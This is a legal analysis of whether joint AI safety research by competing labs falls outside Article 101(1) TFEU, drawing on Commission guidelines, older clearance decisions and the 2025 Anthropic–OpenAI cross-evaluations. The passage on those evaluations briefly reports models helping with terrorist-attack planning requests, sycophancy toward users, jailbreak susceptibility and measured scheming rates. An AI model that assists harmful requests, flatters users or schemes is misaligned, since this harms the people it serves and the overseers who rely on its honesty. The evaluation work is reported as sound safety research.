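# When joint AI safety research by competitors falls outside Article 101(1) TFEU

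## What Article 101(1) prohibits and what it means to fall outside it

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the European Union's main rule against agreements between firms that restrict competition. Article 101(1) prohibits such agreements, and Article 101(3) exempts those that bring enough benefit to make up for the restriction. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both paragraphs alongside the member states' competition authorities and courts. Most of the famous cases involve cartels, in which rivals fix prices or divide customers among themselves, but the prohibition also extends to research. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among its examples of prohibited agreements.

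Companies that compete to sell AI systems also do some of their safety research together. Joint work that does not restrict competition falls outside Article 101(1), and the companies do not have to justify it. Otherwise, they must bring it within the exception in Article 101(3) or stop it. This distinction matters most to the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because there are few of them and an agreement among them could cover much of the field.

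AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to stop people from using them to do harm. Four kinds of it are worth keeping apart, since the legal risk differs among them:

- Understanding how models work. A team might trace which internal parts of a language model become active when it gives a false answer, to learn whether the correct one was also present.
- Training methods. A team might compare ways of rewarding a model during training, looking for one that makes it admit ignorance more often.
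- Tests of dangerous behaviour. A team might write a set of tasks that measures how much help a model gives to someone trying to make a biological weapon.
- Deployed safeguards, meaning protections that run inside a product. A misuse filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack is one.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, touches on all four in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether someone can misuse a system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it and how well they can examine its internals. A misuse filter is already part of what a lab sells, while a study of a model's internals may never lead to a product.

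### The elements of the prohibition

Article 101(1) applies only where two or more undertakings coordinate in some way, their coordination may affect trade between member states, and it appreciably restricts competition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) give the fullest official account of these elements. They are usually called the Horizontal Guidelines because they deal with cooperation between competitors, which are firms at the same level of a market.

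An undertaking is any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it is financed. The frontier labs plainly qualify, while whether a university or nonprofit qualifies depends on what it does. Companies under common control count as a single undertaking, so joint research by Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind does not involve an agreement between competitors. If rival labs found a joint research company, the Commission will generally still apply Article 101 to the agreement that creates it, unless the company is a complete enough business to fall under the merger rules instead.

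Article 101(1) can cover coordination without a formal contract. An agreement exists once the parties have expressed a common will to cooperate. Oxford University Press' *EU competition law*, a textbook, includes informal "gentleman's agreements" in this category. It also treats a trade association's recommendations, even non-binding ones, as decisions within Article 101 if its members normally follow them. Firms that have not reached an agreement may still engage in a concerted practice if they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation and then act on the market accordingly. The safety talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had held for weeks by September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, could therefore count as coordination even without a contract. However, coordination infringes Article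 101(1) only if it restricts competition.

The prohibition of all these forms rests on the principle that each firm must decide for itself how to act on the market. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* cites this principle from a group of cases that reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in 1973, and describes the typical offence as one that reduces uncertainty about what competitors will do next. Sharing a finding about how language models store facts does little to reduce that uncertainty, but sharing a timetable for releasing the next model reduces it a great deal.

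The effect on trade between member states need only be possible, but it must be appreciable. The European Commission presumes that the effect is not appreciable when both the parties' combined share is at most 5% on every affected market in the Union and their combined yearly EU turnover in the products concerned is at most €40 million. Evidence can rebut this presumption. It might cover two small startups, but a frontier lab that sells the same service in every member state will rarely be able to rely on it.

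### Restriction by object and by effect

Some agreements are so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove their effects on the market. Lawyers call these restrictions by object, and price-fixing between competitors is the standard example. The Court of Justice interprets the category strictly. An authority has to look at the agreement's content, its aims, and its economic and legal context, including how the market actually works. It may then rely on solid experience with agreements of that type, or on specific features of the agreement that show it is harmful.

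According to the European Commission, an authority may consider the parties' intentions but need not prove bad intent, so a sincere wish to prevent accidents will not by itself take a safety research agreement out of the category of restrictions by object. The Commission also says that the agreement need not have a direct link to consumer prices, because Article 101 protects the structure of the market and competition as such. The parties may respond by pointing to the agreement's pro-competitive effects, but only as part of the context. Those effects must be proven, relevant, specific to the agreement, and significant enough to raise doubt that the agreement is sufficiently harmful to belong in the category.

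Every other agreement requires an examination of its effects. To restrict competition by effect, an agreement must have, or be likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on at least one parameter of competition, such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. Because innovation is one of these parameters, a research project that does not involve prices can still raise a problem. The agreement must also reduce the firms' independence in making decisions, either by binding them or by changing their incentives.

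The method is to compare competition under the agreement with what would have happened without it. Suppose two labs write a common set of tests for whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. If neither would have written such tests alone, the joint project has not reduced competition. If each was about to publish its own and would have tried to outdo the other, the project has replaced some rivalry, and the next step is to ask how much that rivalry mattered and whether other developers still provide it. Market power also matters, but Article 101(1) normally requires less of it than the dominance that triggers the EU's separate rules on powerful single firms.

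### Agreements of minor importance

Article 101(1) does not prohibit agreements whose effect on competition is too small to be appreciable. Under a notice the Commission issued in 2014, an agreement between actual or potential competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined market share is no more than 10% on any market the agreement affects. The threshold drops to 5% where parallel networks of similar agreements together restrict competition in a market. An agreement above the threshold is not presumed unlawful, but the parties must assess it on its facts or have it assessed.

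The market-share threshold does not protect restrictions by object. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an agreement with an anti-competitive object that may affect trade between member states is by its nature an appreciable restriction, whatever its concrete effects. This is because a market-share test roughly estimates how much an agreement could matter in practice, and the law does not require that inquiry for restrictions by object.

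Two startups with 3% of a market each can thus study the internals of their models together without much concern, but they cannot agree on what to charge for a misuse filter. The threshold probably gives the largest labs little protection, since a few firms are likely to hold most of any market for frontier models, though much would depend on how an authority defined the market.

### "Not caught" and "caught but exempt"

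The assessment has two steps. The first is to determine whether the agreement restricts competition, by object or by effect, under Article 101(1). The second applies only if it does, and is to determine whether Article 101(3) provides a defence. An agreement can be lawful at either step, but which one the parties have to rely on matters a good deal to them.

One difference is the burden of proof. Under Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law for competition cases, whoever alleges a restriction has to prove it. Once an authority or a claimant has done so, the companies have to prove the defence. If they fail, their agreement is void and they risk a fine. This is awkward for research because the companies would have to show that a project is likely to produce benefits, often before anyone knows its results.

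To rely on the defence, the parties would also have to satisfy all four of its conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Its restrictions must be indispensable to those gains. Consumers must receive a fair share of the gains, at least enough to compensate them for the lost competition. And the agreement must not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The third condition looks hard to meet for safety research in particular, because the European Commission takes "consumers" to mean the parties' customers and later purchasers, and much of the benefit of a safer model may go to people who never bought access to it.

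An agreement that falls outside Article 101(1) does not have to meet any of these conditions. Two labs could spend a year on a joint study of model internals and learn nothing, and they would still have done nothing unlawful, provided the study did not restrict competition. A large benefit does not take an agreement outside Article 101(1), because the Commission, citing the Court's judgment in *Generics (UK)* (2020), weighs good effects against bad only at the second step. A lab that argues that the safety gain justifies restricting competition has therefore already conceded, at the first step, that the agreement restricts competition.

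The same distinction determines whether the parties need the R&D block exemption, Regulation (EU) 2023/1066. A block exemption sets conditions in advance, and companies that meet them do not have to justify their agreement individually under Article 101(3). The Commission assumes that such agreements will generally satisfy the four tests. All parties must have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use, though the agreement may limit commercial use to some extent. If the parties do not plan to exploit the results jointly, each must also give the others access to any existing know-how that is indispensable for using the results. Where two or more of the parties compete, their combined market share must not exceed 25% when they enter into the agreement. This limit does not apply to research aimed at products that would create an entirely new market.

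The European Commission suggests that, for convenience, companies planning joint research may wish to look at the block exemption first. This is sensible for small developers, who can check a list of conditions and stop there, but it may help the leading labs less if their combined share is above 25%. The regulation also covers research into "contract products" and "contract technologies", meaning products, technologies or processes that arise out of the joint work. A study meant only to explain how models behave fits that description poorly. An agreement is not unlawful just because it falls outside the block exemption. The parties must then assess it individually, starting with whether it restricts competition at all.

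### The force of the Guidelines and the reach of the Treaty

Since 2004 companies have had to judge their own agreements under Article 101, with no authority to approve them in advance. The Commission wrote the Horizontal Guidelines to help them do this. The Guidelines do not bind the EU courts, and the Commission acknowledges in them that the Court of Justice may interpret Article 101 differently. It also warns against using them as a checklist, since each case depends on its own facts. However, the Commission cannot depart from its published guidance without giving reasons, so a lab that stays well within the text has a fairly good idea of how the Commission would approach its project. It has less assurance about how a national court would.

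Most frontier labs are American, but Article 101(1) protects competition within the EU's internal market, wherever companies are based or sign their agreements. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition reached foreign producers who had carried out their price coordination by selling to buyers in the Community, as the EU then was. In *Intel* (2017), it accepted that foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU are also enough. Two labs that agree in California on how to build a safeguard, and then sell the product containing it in Paris and Warsaw, should expect Article 101 to apply if the agreement restricts competition there. According to a summary of *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, by the competition lawyer Stijn Huijts, safety coordination among the leading labs could raise issues under Article 101, particularly if it restricts innovation or puts new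 entrants at a disadvantage.

The question became pressing on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal in varying forms within hours. Amodei addressed his request to Washington and, as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out, did not mention Europe. An American waiver would leave Article 101 in force in Europe.

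## Research by firms that do not compete or could not do the work alone

Because Europe has no waiver, labs must first ask under Article 101 whether a joint project restricts competition at all. The European Commission gives two reasons why joint research often does not. The partners may not be competitors, so there is no competition between them to restrict, or they may be competitors who could not have done this particular work separately, so the agreement does not replace any independent work.

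Joint research by non-competitors generally does not restrict competition as long as none of them has market power. A firm with market power can harm outsiders through a deal with a non-competitor, for example by taking exclusive rights to something every other developer needs. The Commission's typical example of joint research by non-competitors involves two firms with complementary assets, technologies or skills, neither of which could do the research alone within a short time. A preference for working together is not enough; there must be objective evidence that each firm could not do the research alone, for example because it lacks technical capability, finance, skilled workers or technology.

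If firms could not, for objective reasons, carry out a project independently, their agreement will generally have no restrictive effects, even if they are direct competitors. This does not hold if they could have carried out the project with less stringent restrictions. Two labs that need each other for an experiment may run it together, but they cannot use that need to justify a promise to stay out of the subject for five years if the experiment would have worked without the promise. Inability to work alone is also relevant only to an agreement's effects, so it does not help firms that use a research project to fix prices.

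### Who counts as a potential competitor

Two firms are actual competitors if they are active on the same product market in the same geographic area. A firm is a potential competitor if, without the agreement, it would probably make the investments needed to enter the other's market within a short period. Suppose a lab plans joint research with a small company that sells a misuse filter to businesses running AI models. The lab has a filter inside its own product but does not sell one separately. Whether the two are potential competitors depends on how likely the lab would be to start selling its filter separately within a short period without the agreement.

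The European Commission considers whether a firm has real and concrete possibilities of entering the market and competing there, and disregards a hypothetical possibility or a mere wish. This lab has the means to enter because it has engineers and a working filter. It must also be likely to enter, since a rich lab could afford to enter almost any software market without being a potential competitor in all of them.

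Preparatory steps are the best evidence that the lab is likely to enter the market. A budget, a team, talks with customers and a version of the filter that runs on other companies' models would together make a strong case, but a single slide in an old presentation would not. Barriers to entry rule out potential competition only if the lab could not overcome them. A patent held by the small company would not be enough to do so, since the Court of Justice held in *Lundbeck* (2021) that a patent is not in itself an insurmountable barrier. The structure of the market and its legal and economic context matter too. If customers always take their filter from whoever supplies their model, for instance, a separate filter may be hard for anyone to sell.

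The small company's own view of the lab also counts. If the company keeps its price down or improves its filter because it expects the lab to enter the market, the lab is already putting competitive pressure on it. The company's board papers could therefore become evidence that the two firms compete.

The last consideration is how soon a firm could enter the market. What counts as a short period depends on the facts, but the R&D block exemption sets a ceiling of three years. The Commission normally looks further ahead for a party to the agreement than for an outsider, which must be able to enter quickly because it matters only if the threat of its entry restrains the parties now. Three years is a long time in AI. OpenAI's leading models of June 2025 had a successor by early August, and a company with nothing to sell today could easily have a product in three years. AI firms will therefore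 find it harder than most to show that they are not potential competitors. Even if they succeed, they may still compete in innovation, which the definition does not cover.

### Cartons, mobile networks and tyres

Before companies had to assess their own agreements, they could ask the Commission for a negative clearance, a formal statement that it saw no reason to act under Article 85(1), now Article 101(1). The Commission granted two clearances in 1990 on the ground that the firms could not have done the work alone. That reasoning did not apply in a 1988 decision on tyres.

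The European Commission's decision in *Elopak/Metal Box* (1990) concerned Odin, a company owned equally by Elopak, a Norwegian maker of milk cartons, and Metal Box, a British maker of cans. Odin was to develop a carton with a metal lid that would keep foods such as soup for several months, and the machines to fill it. Elopak's experience with cartons was mainly in liquids, and it had no complete, proven technology for filling them under sterile conditions. Metal Box had no experience with the board the carton needed. Neither could enter the market soon without the other's knowledge, which would have taken large investments and a long time to build up. The Commission concluded that the parents were neither actual nor potential competitors in the new product, and that neither was likely to develop it alone.

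Metal Box had its own research centre and a yearly turnover of about 1.5 billion ecus, the unit that preceded the euro, and it made a plastic milk can that it filled under sterile conditions. But it lacked a specific body of knowledge, and the European Commission accepted that this was enough to show it could not do the work alone. The Commission also checked whether the venture would shut out others, and found several can makers with know-how at least equal to Metal Box's. Both parents remained free to research rival packaging, provided they did not use each other's know-how or Odin's improvements to do it.

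In *Konsortium ECR 900* (1990), the European Commission cleared an agreement between three established electronics groups, AEG, Alcatel and Nokia, to develop, make and sell equipment for GSM, the digital mobile telephone system that European network operators planned to introduce in 1991. The Commission decided that no company would realistically take this on alone. The firms estimated the development cost at 300 to 500 million Deutschmarks, which they would have to find by 1990. Qualified engineers were scarce, and nobody could increase their number quickly. The operators' calls for tenders set tight deadlines. Only 15 operators could buy the system, and a firm that won no contract would have little other use for its work. The Commission cleared the joint selling because firms that could not supply the system separately could not have competed to sell it.

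The Commission's decision was generous. AEG belonged to the Daimler-Benz group, which could presumably have raised the money, so the Commission must have asked whether the risk was reasonable for a single firm, not whether any firm could pay. Its list of rival suppliers is also slightly at odds with its conclusion. Most were consortia, but Motorola is listed alone, using components from other companies. At least one firm had therefore found a way to bid without a partner, though apparently not by developing the whole system.

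The European Commission did find a restriction of competition in *Continental/Michelin* (1988). Continental had been working since 1979 on a tyre that could run for several hundred kilometres after a puncture, and in 1983 it agreed to develop the tyre with Michelin, which had spent years on run-flat systems of its own. The two firms had about 46% of the Community's car tyre market in 1986. The Commission inferred that they had in practice agreed to stop pursuing separate systems and concentrate on Continental's, which left carmakers with one system where they might have had a choice. The firms had also agreed not to license the technology separately, and each had promised the other six months' notice before putting the tyre on sale.

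The companies had argued that Continental might never have solved the technical problems alone, or only after a long delay. The European Commission considered this argument only when deciding whether to grant an exemption. It did not decide whether the argument was economically sound, because Michelin's contribution had clearly enriched the project. It also treated the gain in road safety as a reason to exempt the agreement. It exempted the joint research until the end of 1998 and required the companies to report to it every two years.

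Continental's difficulties may have been as real as Elopak's, but Michelin had a competing system to give up, while neither of Odin's parents had a competing carton. An authority would therefore ask what each lab was already working on before considering any claim about how hard the work was. The old clearances also depended on facts the companies supplied, such as the cost estimate for GSM, so they help a lab only if its own facts are similar.

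### Whether frontier labs compete in the research itself

OpenAI and Anthropic compete in AI models, so they cannot present themselves as non-competitors in general, but their relationship may differ from one project to the next. The European Commission gives the example of three leading renewable energy companies that sign a memorandum setting out a common research agenda and leave the projects to later agreements. The memorandum relates to no specific project, so it is impossible to tell whether the companies compete for its purposes, even though all three work in the same field. The Commission concludes that the memorandum does not restrict competition. Labs could sign a similar framework for safety research, but each project under it would need its own assessment.

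Under the block exemption, a firm is an actual competitor if it already supplies a product, technology or process that the research could improve, substitute or replace. Two labs that sell AI models are therefore competitors in a project to develop a misuse filter or a training method that makes models admit ignorance more often, because either would improve what they sell. Their status is less clear when the project develops tests for dangerous behaviour. A lab that does not sell tests has no test product to improve, but it may well use the results to improve its model. A study of how models store facts may not be aimed at any product, and the labs would then probably fall outside the definition.

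Labs may also compete for customers on safety. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused training after a series of hacks by AI agents, and that they now seemed to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety. The apparent competition is a journalist's impression, and a competition authority would want evidence that customers choose between models on safety. If it found such evidence, neither lab could easily argue that its safety research was unrelated to their rivalry.

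For most of their joint safety work, the leading labs will therefore have to argue that they could not do it alone. They cannot credibly plead lack of money, since Fortune described both companies as reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings. *Konsortium ECR 900* does leave room for a narrower argument, because the Commission weighed the cost against the chance of earning it back. A lab might argue that no company would spend a billion dollars on a safety experiment that leads to no product. But the GSM firms faced deadlines set by others and had only a handful of customers, and a lab that could fund the experiment but thinks it a poor use of money looks more unwilling than unable to do the work alone.

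A shortage of staff is a better argument, given the weight the Commission gave to the scarcity of engineers in the GSM case, but the large labs already have safety teams doing this work. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write that companies such as Anthropic do much of the field's work on alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) internally and publish it late or not at all. They add that no single team can explore every productive idea for such tests. This is surely true, but it means that two teams will find more ideas than one team would. In *Continental/Michelin* that kind of benefit helped the firms get an exemption but did not take their agreement outside the prohibition.

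Computing power is scarce even at the top of the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that in June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the access that Windsurf, a coding tool, had to its models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, gave limited computing resources as one reason. The other reason was strategic, since OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. A lab that manages a shortage by choosing which customers to serve can also choose to set some capacity aside for safety research. Its claim that it could not do the research alone would be more convincing if the experiment needed more computing power than either collaborating lab could free up within a reasonable time. A small developer could much more easily argue that it lacked the money, staff or computing power.

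### The cross-tests of 2025

A lab can also be unable to do research alone because a rival controls something it needs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and each published its results on 27 August. Each used the other's public API, the interface through which outside developers reach a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models because they would have interfered with the other's tests.

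Anthropic's researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with two of their own. They did the largest part of the work with an automated auditor, a version of Anthropic's model Claude that invented scenarios and played the user in thousands of long conversations. Bowman and colleagues report that o3 mostly behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too easily.

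OpenAI (2025) ran four groups of tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to draw out false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of some other goal.

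Neither company presented the results as a precise ranking. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that relied on the models' private reasoning. They also ran OpenAI's models in software they had built for Claude, which is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of the conversations.

Either company could have done some of this without the other's help. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was already comparing Claude with its own models through ordinary developer access, in tests that covered subjects such as self-harm and defamation. But that access depended on Anthropic, whose terms forbid customers to use its models to develop competing products. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced on 1 August that it had revoked OpenAI's access over a breach of its terms, and OpenAI replied that it had used the access for standard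 benchmarking and safety improvements. The announcement came after Anthropic had finished its tests but before either company had published. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify.

Relaxed filters were even harder to get without the other lab's cooperation, because only the company that runs a filter can relax it. A tester who has to leave the filters on learns how the model and its filters perform together, but may never learn what the model would do without them. To run tests on these terms, each lab needed something that only the other could provide, much as Elopak and Metal Box did.

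This should not be decisive on its own, because it is true of almost anything a rival keeps to itself, including its future prices. It matters more that the exercise does not seem to have replaced any of the labs' own work. Both labs already tested their own models and continued to do so, and neither appears to have dropped a line of research as Michelin had. OpenAI also did not delay its next model, and launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out. On these facts, the exercise very probably had no restrictive effect.

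The labs exchanged results before publishing them, which Bowman and colleagues say was to avoid major misunderstandings. That looks harmless, particularly because other developers could soon read the same findings. A promise to publish only what both labs approved, or to delay releasing a model until the other lab had tested it, would be harder to defend because the tests could have gone ahead without either promise.

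### Whether outside evaluators could have done it

One objection is that rivals did not need to deal with each other, because independent evaluators do this kind of work. One of them, Apollo Research, helped arrange the cross-tests. Another, METR, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that Anthropic's own models would act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI itself named two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, as particularly useful for standardising such tests.

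The objection does not quite meet the Commission's test, which is whether the parties could have carried out the project independently, not whether somebody else could have. An evaluator would also have needed both labs to relax their filters, and it would not have had their internal tests, although the labs could have shared or published those. In their account of the cross-tests, Bowman and colleagues call open release a more scalable approach and expect close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety evaluations. Anthropic was already releasing some of its test materials, which OpenAI could run on its own models without a joint project.

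An authority could therefore fairly ask why the two labs had to work together. The question matters little for an exercise that did not restrict competition. It would matter much more for a standing arrangement in which each lab tested the other's unreleased models, because the testers would learn what their rival was about to sell and roughly when. It would be less restrictive to have an independent evaluator test the models and pass on only the safety findings.

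### Chipmakers, hospitals and specialist firms

Joint research is less likely to fall within Article 101(1) when a lab's partner is in another line of business. Suppose a lab and a chipmaker study how a chip could detect that someone is running a stolen model on it. Their skills are complementary, because the lab knows how its models use a chip and the chipmaker knows what the chip can measure. They are non-competitors if neither has realistic plans to enter the other's market. That could change if the lab had a prototype chip and was already talking to buyers. A leading chipmaker may also have market power, so a clause reserving the new feature for one lab would need separate attention.

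A simpler case is a hospital helping a lab find out when a model gives dangerous medical advice. The hospital has doctors who can judge the answers but no realistic prospect of building a frontier model, and the lab is not close to treating patients. The work would raise competition concerns mainly if the lab had market power and took exclusive rights to medical records that other developers could not replace.

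The small company with the misuse filter needs more care than either of them. Joint work with a lab looks complementary because the company cannot train a frontier model, but the lab may be able to build a better filter by itself. *Continental/Michelin* suggests that one partner's inability is not enough when the other has a rival project to abandon. The European Commission also warns about a major player cooperating with a smaller firm that is about to launch a product that could threaten the larger firm's position. If the small company was months away from selling a much better filter to the lab's competitors, the joint project could delay their access to it.

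## Basic research and distance from the market

Joint research by labs that could each have done it alone may still fall outside Article 101(1) if it is remote enough from anything they sell. For example, two carmakers that jointly study why a ceramic cracks have not agreed on anything about their next engines, and neither knows yet whether the findings will have commercial value. The European Commission has accepted some version of this argument since 1968, but it has changed the wording several times, and the 2023 wording is harder to apply to AI safety than the earlier ones.

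### The wording from 1968 to 2023

In July 1968 the European Commission published a notice on cooperation between firms. *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 418/85* (1985), the first block exemption for research agreements, restates the notice's position that joint research and joint development of the results generally fell outside the prohibition "up to but not including the stage of industrial application". Partners could apparently go as far as a working prototype, and had to worry about the prohibition only when they began to use the results in production.

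Under the 1985 regulation, however, the prohibition could apply even to research far from the market if the partners agreed not to do other research in the same field, because each then gave up the chance to get ahead of the others. The regulation exempted such a promise while the joint programme was running, but not after it ended. Partners who competed qualified for the exemption only if they made no more than 20% of the products the research could improve or replace.

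The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1217/2010* (2010) still contained the 1968 sentence, together with the exception, and expired only on 30 June 2023.

By then the Commission was also using a second formula. In its Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission (2011) wrote that most research agreements do not fall under Article 101(1). Its first example was that many agreements on research "at a rather early stage, far removed from the exploitation of possible results" fall outside the article. Exploitation means making, selling or licensing something based on the research. This formula was probably narrower than the 1968 one, because a project can be well short of industrial application without being at an early stage.

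The 2011 Guidelines also limited the European Commission's scrutiny of early research. In pharmaceuticals, outsiders can often tell at an early stage which firms are working towards the same new drug. In industries where research was not organised clearly enough for that, the Commission would not normally assess an agreement's impact on innovation, and would consider only existing products and technologies. Much AI safety research would probably have been treated this way, since labs do not publish a list of their projects and quite different lines of work can lead to the same safeguard.

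The European Commission's *Draft revised horizontal Guidelines* (2022) omitted the early-stage sentence from its list of agreements that normally do no harm. The draft put more weight on innovation competition, which is rivalry between separate research efforts aimed at future products or technologies. It counted any research with a specific aim as part of this rivalry, even if nobody could yet say what product or technology would result.

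The final text of June 2023 has two categories where the 2011 text had one. The first is basic research, which the European Commission defines as experimental or theoretical work "undertaken primarily to acquire new knowledge" of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts. Cooperation on it generally does not restrict competition. The second is early innovation efforts, meaning research directed towards a particular application or use but not closely related to a specific product or technology. The Commission gives no general assurance about these and warns that an agreement on them can reduce or slow down innovation, so the parties have to consider whether theirs will.

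The Commission's definition of basic research closely follows the one in the OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), a handbook for research statistics, which adds that the researchers have no particular application or use in view. The Commission left out that condition but used nearly the same words to describe early innovation efforts. The two categories therefore seem to differ in what the researchers aim to do. A project many years from any product can still be an early innovation effort if somebody has a use for it in mind.

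### Whether the 2023 text is narrower

Suppose two labs train small experimental models in different ways to see which are least likely to deceive people. They plan no product and will publish whatever they find. Before July 2023 they could have cited the 1968 sentence, because they were not applying anything industrially, and probably the 2011 one as well. But they have a use in view, which is to build models that deceive people less, so under the current text their project is probably an early innovation effort, and they have to ask who else is doing comparable work.

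On paper, the route outside Article 101(1) is now narrower for early-stage applied research. The block exemption no longer restates the 1968 sentence, and the European Commission has dropped its promise in the 2011 Guidelines not to examine innovation in loosely organised fields. For those fields, the Commission now suggests looking at the nature of the research, the teams' specialisation and past results, and perhaps measures such as research spending or patents.

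The assessment of early research has partly moved from the first step, whether Article 101(1) applies, to the second, whether the agreement is exempt. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), the current block exemption, sets no market-share limit where the parties do not compete in products or technologies that the results could improve, substitute or replace. Its recitals give research "not closely related to a specific product, technology or process" as an example. The regulation's definitions refer to products and technologies arising from the joint work, but this example suggests that the Commission did not mean them to exclude all early research. Unlike research outside Article 101(1), however, research that relies on the exemption has to meet its conditions.

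Companies probably lose less in practice than the change in wording suggests. In 2011 the Commission wrote only that "many" early agreements fell outside Article 101(1), which gave no particular project a guarantee. Its new sentence on basic research is firmer. The Commission also accepts that research agreements without joint exploitation rarely restrict competition, and do so only if they restrict innovation competition. When it assesses early research, it takes into account that the outcome is uncertain.

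Law firms read the 2023 package differently. The VBB (2023) client alert concluded that it made only minor changes to the rules on research agreements. Bristows' *The New EU R&D Block Exemption and Guidelines* (2023) welcomed some of the final text but argued that other changes made an already difficult area less certain. Its main example was the more cautious wording on firms that cannot do the research alone, and it did not comment on basic research. VBB is probably right about most industries. A carmaker's work on a new alloy is usually easy to distinguish from its work on next year's engine, and the old and new texts would mostly lead to the same answer for either. The new distinction matters more in AI safety, where researchers who want to understand a model usually also want to make it safer.

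The European Commission's *Explanatory Note on the Main Changes Proposed* (2023) does not mention either the sentence about early research or the one about basic research. It records a concern that the block exemption might not protect innovation competition well enough where market shares are of no use. The Commission therefore revised the regulation and the research chapter of the Guidelines to make clearer that firms with no competing products may still compete in innovation. If the Commission was worried about competition between firms before they have products, keeping a general statement that early research is harmless would have been awkward.

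The European Commission's *Review of the R&D Block Exemption Regulation* (2022) summarises a September 2022 workshop with 33 participants from law firms, companies and associations. Several, mainly from companies and law firms, said that research agreements made before a market exists are generally unlikely to raise concerns, because projects often lead to results quite different from those the parties intended. Participants from all three groups also objected to a test in the draft regulation, under which firms competing in innovation could use the block exemption only if at least three comparable rival efforts remained. They said companies do not know enough about each other's research to apply the test.

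The Commission dropped that test. The basic-research sentence was not in the draft's list of normally harmless agreements either. It may have been another concession to the same critics, but that is a guess.

### "Pre-competitive" research and the European carmakers

Companies often call joint work of this kind pre-competitive. The term has no fixed legal meaning. It does not appear in the part of the European Commission's 2023 Guidelines on assessing research agreements under Article 101(1), or in the recitals of the 1985, 2010 and 2023 block exemptions. A lab therefore gains little by writing "pre-competitive" into a contract, and would do better to describe what the researchers will do and produce.

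The best-known use of the idea involves the European Council for Automotive Research and Development (EUCAR), which the main motor manufacturers based in Europe set up to do research together. According to European Sources Online's *R&D agreements in the motor industry* (1998), the Commission announced on 25 September 1998 that it had approved the agreement. The agreement was meant to strengthen the companies' research in economic, technical and ecological fields.

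*Enhanced R&D cooperation in the motor industry*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the terms of the agreement. It set up a way for the carmakers to launch, discuss and approve joint projects on passenger cars, light commercial vehicles, heavy goods vehicles and buses. Each project had to include participants from several European countries and be pre-competitive, meaning that products obtained from the research could not be directly usable in a specific type of vehicle. Research on using ceramics in engines or reducing vehicle noise and pollution was acceptable. The companies undertook to inform the Commission regularly about the projects they carried out.

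CORDIS does not report whether the Commission found that the agreement fell outside the prohibition or exempted it. EUCAR is therefore better evidence of what the Commission was willing to allow than of the limits of Article 101(1). It is still useful because the members were direct competitors in a concentrated industry and the condition was specific enough for an engineer to apply.

The carmakers' project did not have to be basic research in the 2023 sense to be at a distance from the market. Research on ceramics in engines has a practical use in view from the start, and today it would probably count as an early innovation effort. It was distant from the market because each company still had to design its own engine around the material, test it, and decide which cars would get it and at what price. They did that separately, so they continued to compete on what mattered to buyers.

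The arrangement seems to have lasted. CORDIS's *Oil and car industries to collaborate with EU on research* reports that EUCAR later agreed to work with oil industry research organisations and the Commission's Joint Research Centre on reducing carbon dioxide emissions. EUCAR was still active in 2026, and its chair, Helene Niklasson of Volvo Group, describes its work on its website as "pre-competitive collaboration". In another statement there, she calls for innovation to move faster from research to the market. If it does, the members will be less able to rely on their research being far from the market. The subject of the research also gave no protection in 2021, when the Commission found a cartel among five carmakers whose official purpose was to develop parts for cleaner exhausts.

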